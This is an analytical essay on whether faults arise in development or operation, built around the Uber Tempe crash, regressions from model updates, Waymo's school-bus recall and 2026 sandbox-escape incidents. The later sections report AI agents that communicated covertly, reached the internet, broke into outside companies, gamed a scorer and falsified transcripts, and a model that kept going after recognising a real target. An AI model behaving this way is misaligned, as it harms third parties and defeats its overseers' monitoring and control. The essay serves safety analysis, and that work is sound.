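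The operator had been streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down about six seconds before the crash and looked up again about one second before it. According to the NTSB, an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice the woman and begin to respond in time to prevent the crash.

### Sorting the factors

Uber was still developing the system and had never accepted it for service, so drawing the boundary at acceptance would place the whole crash in the development phase. The start of that night's drive is a more useful dividing line here.

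| Factor | Phase | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| No goal of crossing away from a crosswalk | Development | Designers left it out |
| Lost position history | Development | Designers made it depend on an unchanged classification |
| Wrong and changing classifications | Development | The system had this weakness before the drive |
| One-second delay and no hard braking to reduce an impact | Development | Designers chose this to limit false alarms |
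| Disabled Volvo braking | Development | Uber modified a finished car |
| Operator watching a show | Operation | It happened during the drive |
| One operator instead of two | Resists assignment | It was a staffing decision that followed a design change |
| Weak supervision and no safety manager | Resists assignment | These problems affected both development and driving |
| Woman crossing away from a crosswalk | Resists assignment | It was an event in use that Uber had reason to expect |

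In the autumn of 2017, Uber stopped putting a second operator in each car. A new tablet had made it easier to record unusual events, and using one operator per car allowed the company to test more cars. The decision took effect during drives, but Uber made it before this drive and relied on a change to the equipment.

Uber also had cameras facing its operators but seldom reviewed the recordings. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it identified 18 operators who had broken its rules on phone use, dismissed nine and retrained the others. There is no evidence that anyone checked recordings of this operator before the crash. Her distraction was an operational problem, and Uber's failure to look for it was a continuing management problem.

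The woman's crossing broke Arizona law, and drugs may have impaired her judgment. But her crossing was a triggering condition for the automated system that the designers should have anticipated. Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and the company trained its operators to expect people to cross outside crosswalks.

Five of the nine factors belong to development, but the NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's risk assessment and supervision, the woman's crossing and Arizona's oversight as contributing factors. The count does not show which factors mattered most, since splitting one design decision into three rows would change it.

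### Two rules for assigning a cause

When a factor is hard to assign to either development or operation, an analyst might choose the phase that could have removed it with the least effort. Another possible rule is to assign the factor to development if the condition was foreseeable at release, and to operation if it was not.

Suppose a delivery company buys 50 of the cars from the invented braking example for a dry city, then moves them to a rainier one. As in the wet winter, rainy nights rise from 2% to 8% of encounters, which raises the miss rate to 1 in 397, over the limit of 1 in 500. Knowing when each change happened is not enough to identify the cause. The detector's weakness in rain came from development, but the detector met its limit when rainy nights were 2% of encounters, and although the move happened during operation, there is nothing wrong with driving in a rainy city.

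To meet the limit after the move, the detector would need a miss rate on rainy nights, *r*, that satisfies

0.92 × 0.001 + 0.08*r* = 0.002.

That gives *r* = 0.0135, or about 1 miss in 74. If halving the miss rate takes four times as many images, lowering it from 1 in 50 to 1 in 74 takes about 2.2 times as many. Suppose the extra images would have cost the makers $400,000 before release.

The delivery company could also solve the problem by moving just over a third of its wet-night driving to other times. Rainy nights would then make up about 5.3% of encounters, the highest share at which the detector still meets its limit. Suppose the new schedule costs the company $20,000 a year in late deliveries, or $100,000 over the cars' remaining five years.

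Under the cost rule, the cause is operational because rescheduling costs a quarter as much as the extra images. But if the makers planned to sell the car in the rainy city, they could have foreseen the condition from public weather records, so under the second rule the cause lies in development.

The verdicts can also be reversed. If the city was dry at release and then had several freak winters nobody could have predicted, the cause is operational under the foreseeability rule. But if the recording cars were already out at night and the extra images would have cost only $50,000, the cause belongs to development under the cost rule.

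The result of the cost rule also depends on how many customers have the problem. If ten delivery companies make the same move, rescheduling costs them $1 million in total, while better training data still costs the makers $400,000. Under the rule, the cause is now a development fault instead of an operational problem, although the detector and the weather in each city are unchanged. Because different companies pay for the two remedies, they may have no reason to choose the one that is cheaper overall.

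The foreseeability rule has a weakness, because its result depends on how the analyst describes the condition. The makers could foresee rain, but perhaps not that rainy nights would make up 8% of encounters. Many things look foreseeable after an accident, so documents written beforehand are better evidence than what people remember.

The Tempe crash has unusually good evidence of this kind. Uber had already caught operators using their phones, so the operator's distraction was foreseeable, and this rule assigns it to the period before the drive. The cost rule could still classify it as an operational problem, because the cars already had cameras and supervisors could have reviewed more of the recordings.

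Foreseeability is the better rule for judging whether the developers did their job, and the cost of the remedy is better for deciding who should act. Neither rule affects when a fault arose. An analyst who calls a cause "operational" should therefore say whether the term refers to when the cause arose, the cheapest remedy, or what the developers could have known.

### Interactions and owners

In systems safety terms, sorting causes by phase can hide how they combined. Kroll and colleagues argue that an accident may have no single root cause, and that blame often falls on the person nearest to it. They use Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when a larger system fails, and give the example of the Tempe operator, whom prosecutors charged with negligent homicide.

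The table of factors hides important connections. Delaying braking for a second was reasonable only if someone was watching the road. Uber relied on the operator to do this, but removed the second operator and seldom checked on the one who remained. The table lists the delay under development and the distraction under operation, and the staffing decision fits neither category. An STPA control diagram would show that all three affected the same task.

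Development faults can also interact. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that, without the one-second delay, the car would probably still have hit the woman at 30 to 35 mph. When the system recognised the emergency, the car was travelling at 43 mph and was about 22 metres from her. The system could decelerate at no more than 7 metres per second squared, and its braking could increase by only 5 metres per second squared each second. After the crash, Uber quadrupled the limit on how quickly braking could increase. With that change and no delay, the impact speed would have been in the low 20s mph.

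Even if an investigator correctly concludes that the crash came from an interaction between the braking delay, the staffing and the operator, someone must still be responsible for each remedy, such as changing the software or checking the recordings. The NTSB does not assign fault or blame, yet it addressed each of its six recommendations to a named body. Two went to the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, two to Arizona, one to an association of vehicle administrators, and one to Uber. In a letter to the regulator, NTSB (2019) asked for a response within 90 days, and NHTSA (2020) replied after 86 days.

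Some remedies require work from more than one organization. To keep Volvo's emergency braking on during automated driving, Uber changed the frequency of its radars and worked with Volvo on which system's braking commands should take priority. Neither company could have solved the whole problem only by correcting a fault in its own system.

Kroll and colleagues say that organisations with strong safety records share responsibility for safety widely but make it clear who is accountable for each decision. At the time of the Tempe crash, Uber's group had no safety division, and its head of operations also had to act as safety manager, with no experience in safety management. The group later created a safety department independent of the development and testing teams.

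An analyst can keep track of how factors interact by recording what each one relied on. For the braking delay, the analyst would record that it relied on an operator watching the road, and would name the person responsible for ensuring this. When Uber proposed removing the second operator, that person would have had to explain why the delay was still safe.

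## Changes to a component already in service

Companies change trained components after people have started to use them, sometimes many times. Avižienis and colleagues count every modification during use as maintenance, along with repairs, and conclude that "maintenance is a development process". An update to a car that has been on the road for two years can therefore introduce a new development fault.

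Each version of the detector is developed and accepted separately. If version 3 recognised people under umbrellas and version 4 does not, the fault arose during the development of version 4, even though the car was already in use. After an accident, an investigator has to find out which version was running.

### Four kinds of change

| Change | Who or what makes it | Can anyone test the result first? | Phase of a new fault |
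|---|---|---|---|
| Periodic retraining | The developers | Yes | Development |
| Learning in use | The component, from the inputs it meets | Usually not | Hard to assign |
| Fleet update | The manufacturer | Yes | Development |
| Replacement by a supplier | The supplier | The customer can, if it has notice | Depends on the system boundary |

These can overlap, since a retrained detector usually reaches the cars as a fleet update.

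Developers who retrain a model periodically often go back to the same starting model and train it on the old and new data together. *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation* (2023) reports that this method produces many errors on inputs that the previous version handled correctly. Such errors are most likely when an update adds categories, according to *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025). The makers of the braking car would face this problem if they added a separate category for people on electric scooters.

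Learning in use is the hardest case to classify. Avižienis and colleagues describe maintenance as involving an external agent, such as a repairman or someone who reloads the software remotely. A pedestrian detector that adjusts its own parameters on the road has no such agent. Suppose it treats every pedestrian the driver doesn't brake for as a false alarm. A driver who often looks at a phone will then train it to ignore people. This is an internal software fault that arises in use. The 2004 taxonomy has no category for it, because its only internal operational faults are forms of physical deterioration. An analyst can instead record two faults, the learning rule the designers chose and the driver's inattention. Testing is a bigger problem, because after a year 50 such cars contain 50 different detectors, and testing one provides little evidence about the others.

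When a fleet update contains a fault, every car receives it. Suppose the fault causes an average of one failure per 10,000 car-days of driving. A fleet of 3,000 cars would then have a failure about every three days. The manufacturer could first try the update on 100 cars for two weeks, but in those 1,400 car-days the chance of seeing no failure is 0.9999¹⁴⁰⁰, or about 87%. Releasing an update in stages limits how many people a fault can hurt, but it reveals only the common faults.

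A fault introduced by a supplier's change can be classified differently for the supplier and the customer. A carmaker that installs a supplier's new detector in its cars is modifying its own system. Some products instead send each input over a network to a model that the supplier runs. Avižienis and colleagues call such a supplier a "provider" and place it in the system's use environment. When the supplier replaces its model, any new fault is a development fault for the supplier and an external, operational fault for the customer, whose own staff changed nothing.

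### When a better average is less safe

Suppose an old model errs on 5% of cases and its replacement on 4%. In 10,000 test cases, errors fall from 500 to 400. The new model's 400 errors could all be on cases that the old model also got wrong, or they could all be new. The totals fit every row of this table:

| How the two models' errors overlap | Newly wrong | Newly right | Wrong in both |
|---|---|---|---|
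| As much as possible | 0 | 100 | 400 |
| As in the image study below | 116 | 216 | 284 |
| Only by chance | 380 | 480 | 20 |
| Not at all | 400 | 500 | 0 |

Up to 4% of all cases can therefore be newly wrong after an update that improves the average. Researchers call these cases "negative flips".

*Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) measured how often replacing an image classifier trained on ImageNet introduces errors on images the old one classified correctly. It compared two copies of one network that differed only in their random starting parameters. Each copy was right on 78.3% of the test images, but they disagreed on 10.4%. If each copy is right in half of those disagreements, replacing one with the other introduces new errors on 5.2% of all images without improving overall accuracy. Even replacing AlexNet, an early network, with a far more accurate one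 introduced new errors on 3% of images.

In another comparison, two versions of a smaller network were each wrong on about 30% of the images. On 6.4% of the images, the older version was right and the newer one was wrong. If the errors had overlapped only by chance, this figure would have been 21%. The actual figure was about 30% of that, and the table's second row uses this ratio. The ratio might be different for a pedestrian detector with far fewer errors.

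New errors can be more dangerous than old ones because people have already built safeguards against the old ones. Suppose the makers know the old model's weaknesses and have added a lower speed limit in fog and a radar check, which together catch 90% of its 500 errors, so 50 get through. The new model in the second row keeps 284 of those errors, of which about 28 get through. If the safeguards catch none of its 116 new errors, about 144 errors get through in total, nearly three times as many as before the update.

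Developers can reduce negative flips during training. Yan and colleagues trained a new network to imitate the old one's outputs, with extra weight on images the old one had classified correctly. This cut the negative flip rate from 6.4% to 2.4%, while the overall error rate rose slightly, from 30.3% to 30.5%. Averaging the outputs of several networks cut the negative flip rate to 1.7% but required about 16 times as many parameters. A simpler method, ordinary training with extra weight on the images the old network had classified correctly, helped a little on ImageNet but raised the negative flip rate on a second dataset from 7.8% to 11.1%.

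Language models have the same problem. In *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, Sheng and Lu (2026) compared successive releases of freely downloadable models. On a set of 164 programming problems, the older models had solved between 43 and 125 of the problems included in the analysis, and each newer model failed on 10 to 17 of those. In every update, the newer model therefore failed on at least 8% of the problems the older one had solved. Sheng and Lu's percentages are not comparable with those of Yan and colleagues, because Sheng and Lu divide by the cases the old model got right and Yan and colleagues divide by all cases. If an old model had solved 43 of 164 problems and the new one failed on ten of those, the rate would be 23% by Sheng and Lu's method and 6% by Yan and colleagues' method.

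As a proof of concept, Sheng and Lu tried to detect the risky inputs and send them to the old model. They found no single warning sign that worked best for every task and every update. Most of the signs also require access to a model's internal values, which suppliers of closed models don't provide. A customer can use this method only if the supplier still offers the old version.

Comparing the two versions is easier before switching. *RAGFlip* (2026) does this for retrievers, the components that find documents for a language model to use, by checking individual queries as well as the average. The makers of the braking car could run both detectors on the same 10,000 images and have someone look at every pedestrian that only the new one misses. Reviewing 116 images at 30 seconds each would take about an hour.

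### Which test evidence survives

Retraining does not cancel everything the makers know about the car. It removes most of what they know about the detector.

| Evidence gathered with the old detector | Status after retraining |
|---|---|
| List of hazards and requirements | Valid if the car's use has not changed |
| Tests of the camera and brakes | Valid if the hardware has not changed |
| Test images and their labels | Reusable, except those the team has used for training or for choosing the new version |
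| Measured miss rates | Apply only to the old detector |
| Tests of resistance to altered inputs | Need repeating |
| Settings of a monitor that reads the detector's internal values | Need new reference values |
| Record of driving without an accident | Applies to the old detector in that car |

A new detector's resistance to altered inputs needs retesting, even on images it still classifies correctly. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) describes updates after which a model still classifies an image correctly, but an attacker can now change the answer by slightly altering the image.

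Changing the component resets the count of failure-free trials to zero, so it must detect another 1,500 pedestrians on rainy nights without a miss. Replaying stored images takes only hours, but after an accident some of them often can't be used as tests because the team has trained on them. If the team adds its pictures of people carrying mattresses to the training data, for example, it needs a second set to show that the retraining worked.

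### Rules for changing a component

The part of ISO/PAS 8800 on operation covers changes to a component in service. The steps are to evaluate risk in the field, choose countermeasures, and then retrain, revalidate, reapprove and redeploy the component. ISO says that AI is too varied and changes too fast for the document to set detailed requirements, so a carmaker has to justify how much retesting is enough.

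Under a law passed in December 2022, the US Food and Drug Administration can approve some changes to a medical device before the manufacturer makes them. The manufacturer submits a "predetermined change control plan", which for AI software describes the intended changes, how the manufacturer will make and test them, and their likely benefits and risks. Once the agency authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. For a sepsis alarm regulated as a device, a plan might cover retraining on a hospital's own records.

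The EU AI Act takes a similar approach to high-risk systems. It requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification", which is a change that the provider did not foresee in its original assessment and that affects compliance with the Act or alters the system's intended purpose. If a system keeps learning in use, changes that the provider defined and documented in advance do not count as substantial. Providers must also monitor their systems after sale. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the duties for some high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and for others to 2 August 2028. The Act mostly leaves cars and aircraft to their own safety laws.

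Aviation restricts learning in use the most. The European aviation agency's 2024 concept paper covers only models that developers train and freeze before approval.

Approving a plan in advance saves work on routine retraining, but the plan's value depends on its tests. If the only condition were a lower average error rate, every update in the table of overlapping errors would pass, including the one with 400 new errors. A plan could also limit the number of new errors or require someone to review each one.

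Under US road safety law, no federal regulator has to approve a car's software update before release. If the update turns out to contain a safety defect, the manufacturer has to issue a recall.

### Waymo and the school buses

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, recalled the software in 3,067 vehicles in December 2025. It described the defect in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Cars that had stopped or were stopping for a school bus would drive on while the bus still had its red lights flashing or its stop arm out.

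The cars already had features to stop them from getting in the way of buses and other priority vehicles. A software release dated 20 August 2025 changed the method for predicting what other road users intended to do. With the new predictions, the software sometimes concluded that a car waiting for a school bus was obstructing it, and the car moved off. According to Waymo, this behaviour appeared only with that release. The older features had been harmless in this situation until the company changed another part of the system, so tests of either part alone might not have exposed the problem. (The recall report does not specify whether Waymo retrained a model or rewrote code.)

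The release reached most of the fleet in mid-September. On 22 September, Waymo's monitoring recorded the first known event, in which a car slowed to 5 mph for a bus and then carried on. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes an event in Atlanta on the same date. A car stopped beside a school bus, then drove around the front of it and down its left side, close to students getting off. NHTSA learned of this from the media and opened an investigation on 17 October. Waymo's system had passed 100 million miles of driving in July, all of them before the August release.

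In October, Waymo's engineers noticed that its cars were passing school buses more often, and identified the cause. The company decided on 30 October not to wait for its next regular release, and installed a correction in every affected car between 5 and 17 November. The new software no longer prioritised getting out of another vehicle's way over staying stopped for a school bus. Waymo knew of 12 citations and no collisions connected with the behaviour. On 2 December, after every affected car had the correction, it decided to issue a recall.

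The next day, NHTSA asked Waymo for the exact software version in each incident and for every related design change since March 2020 (*Information Request ID PE25013-1*, 2025). For each change, Waymo had to give the date, the reason, the versions before and after, and the vehicles that received it. An investigator needs this history to tell whether a failure came from the old software or the corrected version.

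Waymo cars kept passing school buses after the correction. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of one case in Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026. The Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop. Its software then sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" to a remote assistant in Michigan. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus.

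The same violation had recurred, but a different fault may have caused it. The recall concerned software that wrongly judged a car to be in the way, while in January a person gave a wrong answer, which was an operational fault. The system let that answer override flashing lights and two stop arms. This looks like a design decision, so it may be a second development fault that the November correction did not address. The NTSB has not yet determined the cause.

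The published counts do not show how well the correction worked. In January 2026, CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* reported at least two dozen violations in Austin, at least four of them after the correction. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reported that NHTSA opened an inquiry into the correction in November 2026, covering 2,895 vehicles, and said that most of the incidents had occurred after the correction. Either many more incidents followed in early 2026 or NHTSA was counting a different set of events.

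Estimating the violation rate also requires the number of encounters. Waymo told CBS News that its cars safely handle thousands of school bus encounters a week. If the number is 5,000, the 12 citations in the seven weeks to mid-November amount to about one per 3,000 encounters, and the violation rate was higher if some violations were not cited. By the 3/n rule, 90,000 encounters without a violation would support a claim that the rate is below one in 30,000. At 5,000 a week, that would take 18 school weeks. NHTSA had asked Waymo how many times each car had met a stopped school bus, and the answer would replace the assumed 5,000 with an actual count.

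In response to the new inquiry, Waymo said it had received no citations since March 2026 (The Straits Times, *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, 2026). That is encouraging, although the period includes the summer holidays. Waymo has also said that its cars perform better around school buses than human drivers do. Even if this is true, it does not excuse the August release, because according to Waymo the previous version did not have this defect.

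A company can also reduce the danger by limiting where or when its cars drive while it works on the software. Austin's school district asked Waymo to stop operating while school buses were running, and told CBS News that the company had refused. Waymo did restrict freeway driving in a separate 2026 recall, after finding that its cars could enter closed construction zones and continue at speed. NHTSA recorded the restriction as an interim measure while Waymo developed a remedy. That November, California barred Waymo's cars from its freeways after a series of incidents in construction zones, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. Waymo then stopped driving on freeways throughout the US and filed a recall over closed freeway lanes while it was still working on the software.

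## Harm caused during development and testing

Waymo's cars were already carrying passengers when the company found these problems. A system can also hurt people before anyone accepts it for service, as Uber's test car did in Tempe.

"Development hazard" could mean a development fault, such as the shortage of rainy-night images, that does harm later through a finished car. It could also mean danger during development itself, for example when the makers test a half-finished car on a public road. Recording more rainy nights would deal with the fault but would not protect anyone near today's test drive. To protect those people, the makers have to keep them away from the car or have someone ready to stop it.

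Danger during development has no obvious place in the 2004 taxonomy. Avižienis and colleagues describe how the development environment can introduce faults into the system, but say much less about how an unfinished system can harm its surroundings. Their concept of failure doesn't fit such harm well either, because a system doesn't enter its use phase or deliver a service until it has been accepted. Defining a hazard as a state of the system avoids this problem, since a car can be in a hazardous state before it has passed its acceptance tests.

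### How engineers protect people during tests

Before a rocket launch, range safety staff clear people, ships and aircraft from the areas where debris is most likely to fall. If the rocket leaves its planned corridor, a flight termination system can destroy it or shut off its engines. US rules for commercial launches limit the expected number of casualties among the public to 0.0001 per launch. Suppose a rocket has a 1 in 50 chance of breaking up near a stretch of coast, where the debris would injure 0.004 people on average. The expected number of casualties is

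0.02 × 0.004 = 0.00008,

which is within the limit. If a festival doubles the number of people on the coast, the figure rises to 0.00016 and the launch has to wait. Engineers can do this calculation because physics limits where the debris can land.

Companies that test cars on public roads cannot keep everyone else away, so they usually rely on a trained driver to take over. California requires a permit for such tests and $5 million in insurance or an equivalent guarantee, and it can suspend the permit.

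Clinical investigations deliberately expose people to products that are still being tested. In a US trial of a medical device, an ethics board reviews the study and participants normally give informed consent. If the sponsor decides that an unexpected effect poses an unreasonable risk, it must stop the affected part of the trial within five working days of that decision and within 15 working days of first learning of the effect.

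These protections rely on the assumptions that planners know roughly who is exposed, that the system under test will not try to escape, and that someone can react before the harm spreads. All three can be false for an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks by running programs and using other software) if its isolation fails.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had reduced its models' safeguards to measure how well they could exploit software flaws. It ran the agents in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers, and intended them to work separately and without internet access, but they found ways to communicate with each other and reach the internet.

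According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took limited private data and obtained credentials for its messaging platform. They also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. In its first disclosure and later updates, OpenAI (2026) also reported that the agents had used four accounts on four other services. OpenAI said its customers' data was not affected.

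METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. For the investigation, METR, which evaluates AI models, sent two staff members to OpenAI together with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

OpenAI had a warning in late May, more than six weeks before the attack, when an internal team saw an agent exchanging messages and some cases of forbidden internet access. On 5 July, after the agents' activity had made an internal service unavailable, security staff opened an incident. The people leading the response did not know about the message board or understand its significance. They had the service rebuilt, and the evaluations resumed. The agents broke into Hugging Face on 11 July, and Hugging Face disclosed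 the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI's own security alert came on 19 July, and the company connected it to the intrusion the next day.

OpenAI attributes the activity partly to training. Most of it came from a research model that the company never intended to release. In a training run that contributed to this model, complicated forms of cheating became more common, and training then reinforced them. Unauthorised communication between agents also increased.

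The test also had faults. Before the incident, 198 of the 898 tasks (22%) had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the message board. METR explains that many of the agents had tasks that were unintentionally impossible. The agents rarely gave up. OpenAI's monitors of models' written reasoning were not running during these evaluations.

The incident therefore combined a development fault in the model with a hazard that existed during development. Because nobody planned to release the model, an analyst who considered only its use phase would have missed this hazard.

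OpenAI and METR describe the agents' aim somewhat differently. OpenAI first said the models were looking for test solutions, while METR concluded that the agents spent most of their effort learning how the automatic scorer worked. OpenAI's later report is closer to METR's view, because it says that most agents already had the correct answer but wrongly concluded that the scorer would also check how they had obtained it. If METR is right, removing the impossible tasks would have done more to prevent the attack than hiding the answers better.

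METR's review mainly covered 7 to 13 July and left out the earlier incidents in training. The transcripts were so long that the reviewers relied heavily on AI agents to read them, though the reviewers describe these agents as often unreliable. OpenAI could redact non-public information, although METR says any important redactions were mentioned.

After the incident, OpenAI shut down the research model and restricted access to it. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the company also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to deploy. The company strengthened the isolation of its research systems and began training models to stop safely when a task is impossible.

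### Anthropic's three incidents

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to look for similar cases. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reports that six of 141,006 evaluation runs gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. The earliest incidents dated from April.

Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access. They did have access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company whose test environment it was using. The models' task was to break into a fictional target, and they treated the real systems they found as part of the exercise.

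- Claude Opus 4.7 took credentials from one company and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. It continued even after its reasoning recognised that the company was real.
- Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software that ran on 15 real systems in about an hour. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from it to go further into that company's systems. The model's reasoning had considered that it might be on the real internet, then dismissed the possibility.
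- An internal research model broke into a third company's application, but stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

Anthropic says that the newest model behaved best, but cautions that three incidents are not a controlled comparison.

Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. A pilot of 1,000 runs would have had only about a 4% chance of including one of the six, even if the runs had been independent. They were not, since four of the six involved the same company. Checking whether the test machines could reach the internet would have taken one test and would not have depended on catching a rare run.

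Anthropic considers the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The harness is the software and setup around the model. The 2004 taxonomy places a misconfigured test environment in the development phase. Anthropic seems to use "operational" to describe how people ran the test, so a reader who took it to mean "after release" would put the fault in the wrong phase.

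Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations on 23 July, the day it began the review and found the first signs. It notified Irregular and began contacting the affected organisations on 27 July. The two it had reached by the time of its report had not noticed the intrusions. The company said it would extend its monitoring and check vendors more rigorously. According to an AI-generated summary in the OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), Anthropic later also halted training temporarily.

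### OpenAI's incident of 20 September

Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that, during training, an OpenAI agent reached another company's chatbot from an environment that was supposed to have no internet access. OpenAI attributed this to a configuration error and said it had contained the incident.

This time the company's monitors flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*.

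| | OpenAI, July | Anthropic, April to July | OpenAI, 20 September |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Activity** | Evaluation | Evaluation in a partner's environment | Training |
| **What the agents reached** | Hugging Face, four accounts elsewhere and OpenAI's own systems | Systems of three organisations | An outside chatbot |
| **Main stated causes** | Trained-in cheating, unsolvable tasks, unknown software flaws, missing monitors | A misunderstanding that left internet access open | A configuration error |
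| **Time until the company noticed** | Eight days from the break-in, after missed signs in May | About three months for the earliest | 15 minutes |

OpenAI paused training of its most capable models for 11 days and used the time to have teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws and reached the live internet, according to a company statement quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI said it found no route that agents could easily exploit while hiding from its monitors. Training resumed on 1 October without internet access.

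### A hazard analysis of a training run

An analyst can apply STPA to a training run as well as to a car. A hazard comparable to the one in the braking car example would be that agents can alter outsiders' computers while nobody who could stop them knows about it.

The system boundary should include all of the agents, the services they share, the staff who supervise them and any partner's equipment. An analysis of one agent in one sandbox would miss the July attack, which depended on hundreds of agents running at the same time. Anthropic's incidents came from a misunderstanding about equipment that a boundary drawn around Anthropic alone would exclude.

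The analyst also needs to identify who could be harmed. An agent on the internet could reach almost any connected organisation, so the analyst cannot draw the equivalent of a map showing where debris can fall. The security company that ran Mythos 5's software had no connection with the test, and the model had not targeted it. The analyst can still list groups, such as the owners of connected systems and the people whose data they hold, and work out how to notify them. By October, OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity linked to its agents.

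Each connection to the outside needs an entry with its purpose, its owner and the result of a test. An instruction telling the model that it has no internet access is not evidence that it has none. Even connections with an ordinary purpose can be dangerous. Business Standard reports that after July, OpenAI kept a few connections for measurements, logging and authentication, and that its red team later found vulnerabilities in almost every one.

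Records also need protection, because a monitor or investigator who trusts a falsified transcript could draw the wrong conclusion. In July, agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated, though only on a small scale.

The STPA step of examining what each controller knows would also have been useful on 5 July. Resuming the evaluations was an unsafe control action because agents could still find ways to communicate and reach the internet. The people leading the response did not fully understand the situation because they had not received or understood the observations from May, a problem that better isolation alone would not have solved.

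Finally, the analysis has to define when testing must stop. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI now aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern being discovered. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. They are therefore expected to justify continuing, whereas the rule for medical device trials requires a sponsor to stop once it has decided that the risk is unreasonable.

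If both steps take the full time, an agent could continue for an hour. That delay would probably have been short enough in the July incident. When OpenAI replayed the recorded activity through its new monitors, they raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. But Mythos 5's software was available for only about an hour and ran on 15 systems in that time, so an hour's delay could have been too long in that case.

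The replay is also a favourable test of the monitoring, because OpenAI improved the monitoring using what it had learned from the July incident, much as a developer might adjust a detector after looking at the test images. The September incident is better evidence, though it is a single case. The monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing cost of running the models it covers.

### Safety cases before training

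A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a given context. Most safety cases proposed for advanced AI concern a model's release. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* criticises this focus on deployment, because in other industries a safety case starts when development does and continues until the system is retired. An aircraft engine, for example, is safe because of decisions its designers made throughout development, not only because it passed its final tests.

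OpenAI's own rules had a similar gap. The risk process in its *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) applies to models the company has deployed externally, and in some cases to internal deployment where a model might get around oversight. It is unclear whether that would have covered a research model under evaluation.

On 29 September, nine days after the second incident, OpenAI published guidelines for the reinforcement-learning stage of training. Their three parts cover how developers train models to behave, how they contain them and how they monitor them. Developers would have to make a safety case for a training run before it begins, when they can't yet test the finished model. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the company called safety cases "an aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it would be difficult to make them as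 rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. The guidelines do not cover internal or external deployment.

By 18 November, OpenAI was describing safety cases as a process it had introduced. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. During research, the company relies mainly on isolation and monitoring because it cannot yet be confident how the model will behave.

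*Clear, Compelling Arguments* objects to proposals for a separate "pretraining safety case" because decisions at one stage affect the others. The July incident supports this view, since habits a model acquired in training contributed to an attack during evaluation. A review before each stage can still work if the company uses what it learned in the previous stage.

Keeping models off the internet during training also postpones part of the risk. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that OpenAI has built an offline collection of web pages for its models to practise on. A model trained to use the web will still have to use the live web at some point, and may behave differently there. The delay gives the company more time to collect evidence.

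Outsiders have limited means of checking that evidence. METR and Redwood Research reported on 22 October that an earlier pilot review had found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from its monitors. OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has also called for companies to log such incidents and let independent researchers investigate the most serious ones. The investigators would ask how training had produced the behaviour.

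### Is this operation under another name?

One could object that an agent with access to the real world is already in operation, even if its developers say they are still testing it. Hugging Face had to deal with an intrusion regardless of how the agent's status is classified.

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) gives the objection some support, because it defines deployment as releasing a system to certain users or applying it to certain real-world tasks. That definition would include employees using an unreleased model for their work. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes such a case, in which limited internal use of a model revealed failures that earlier evaluations had missed, and the company paused access. Uber's test drives on public roads also fit the definition fairly well.

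The objection fits the July attack and Anthropic's incidents less well. The companies had set artificial tasks and intended the agents to have no internet access. The 2024 paper defines development as designing, training and fine-tuning a system and applying safeguards to it. Such evaluations do not clearly fall under either definition.

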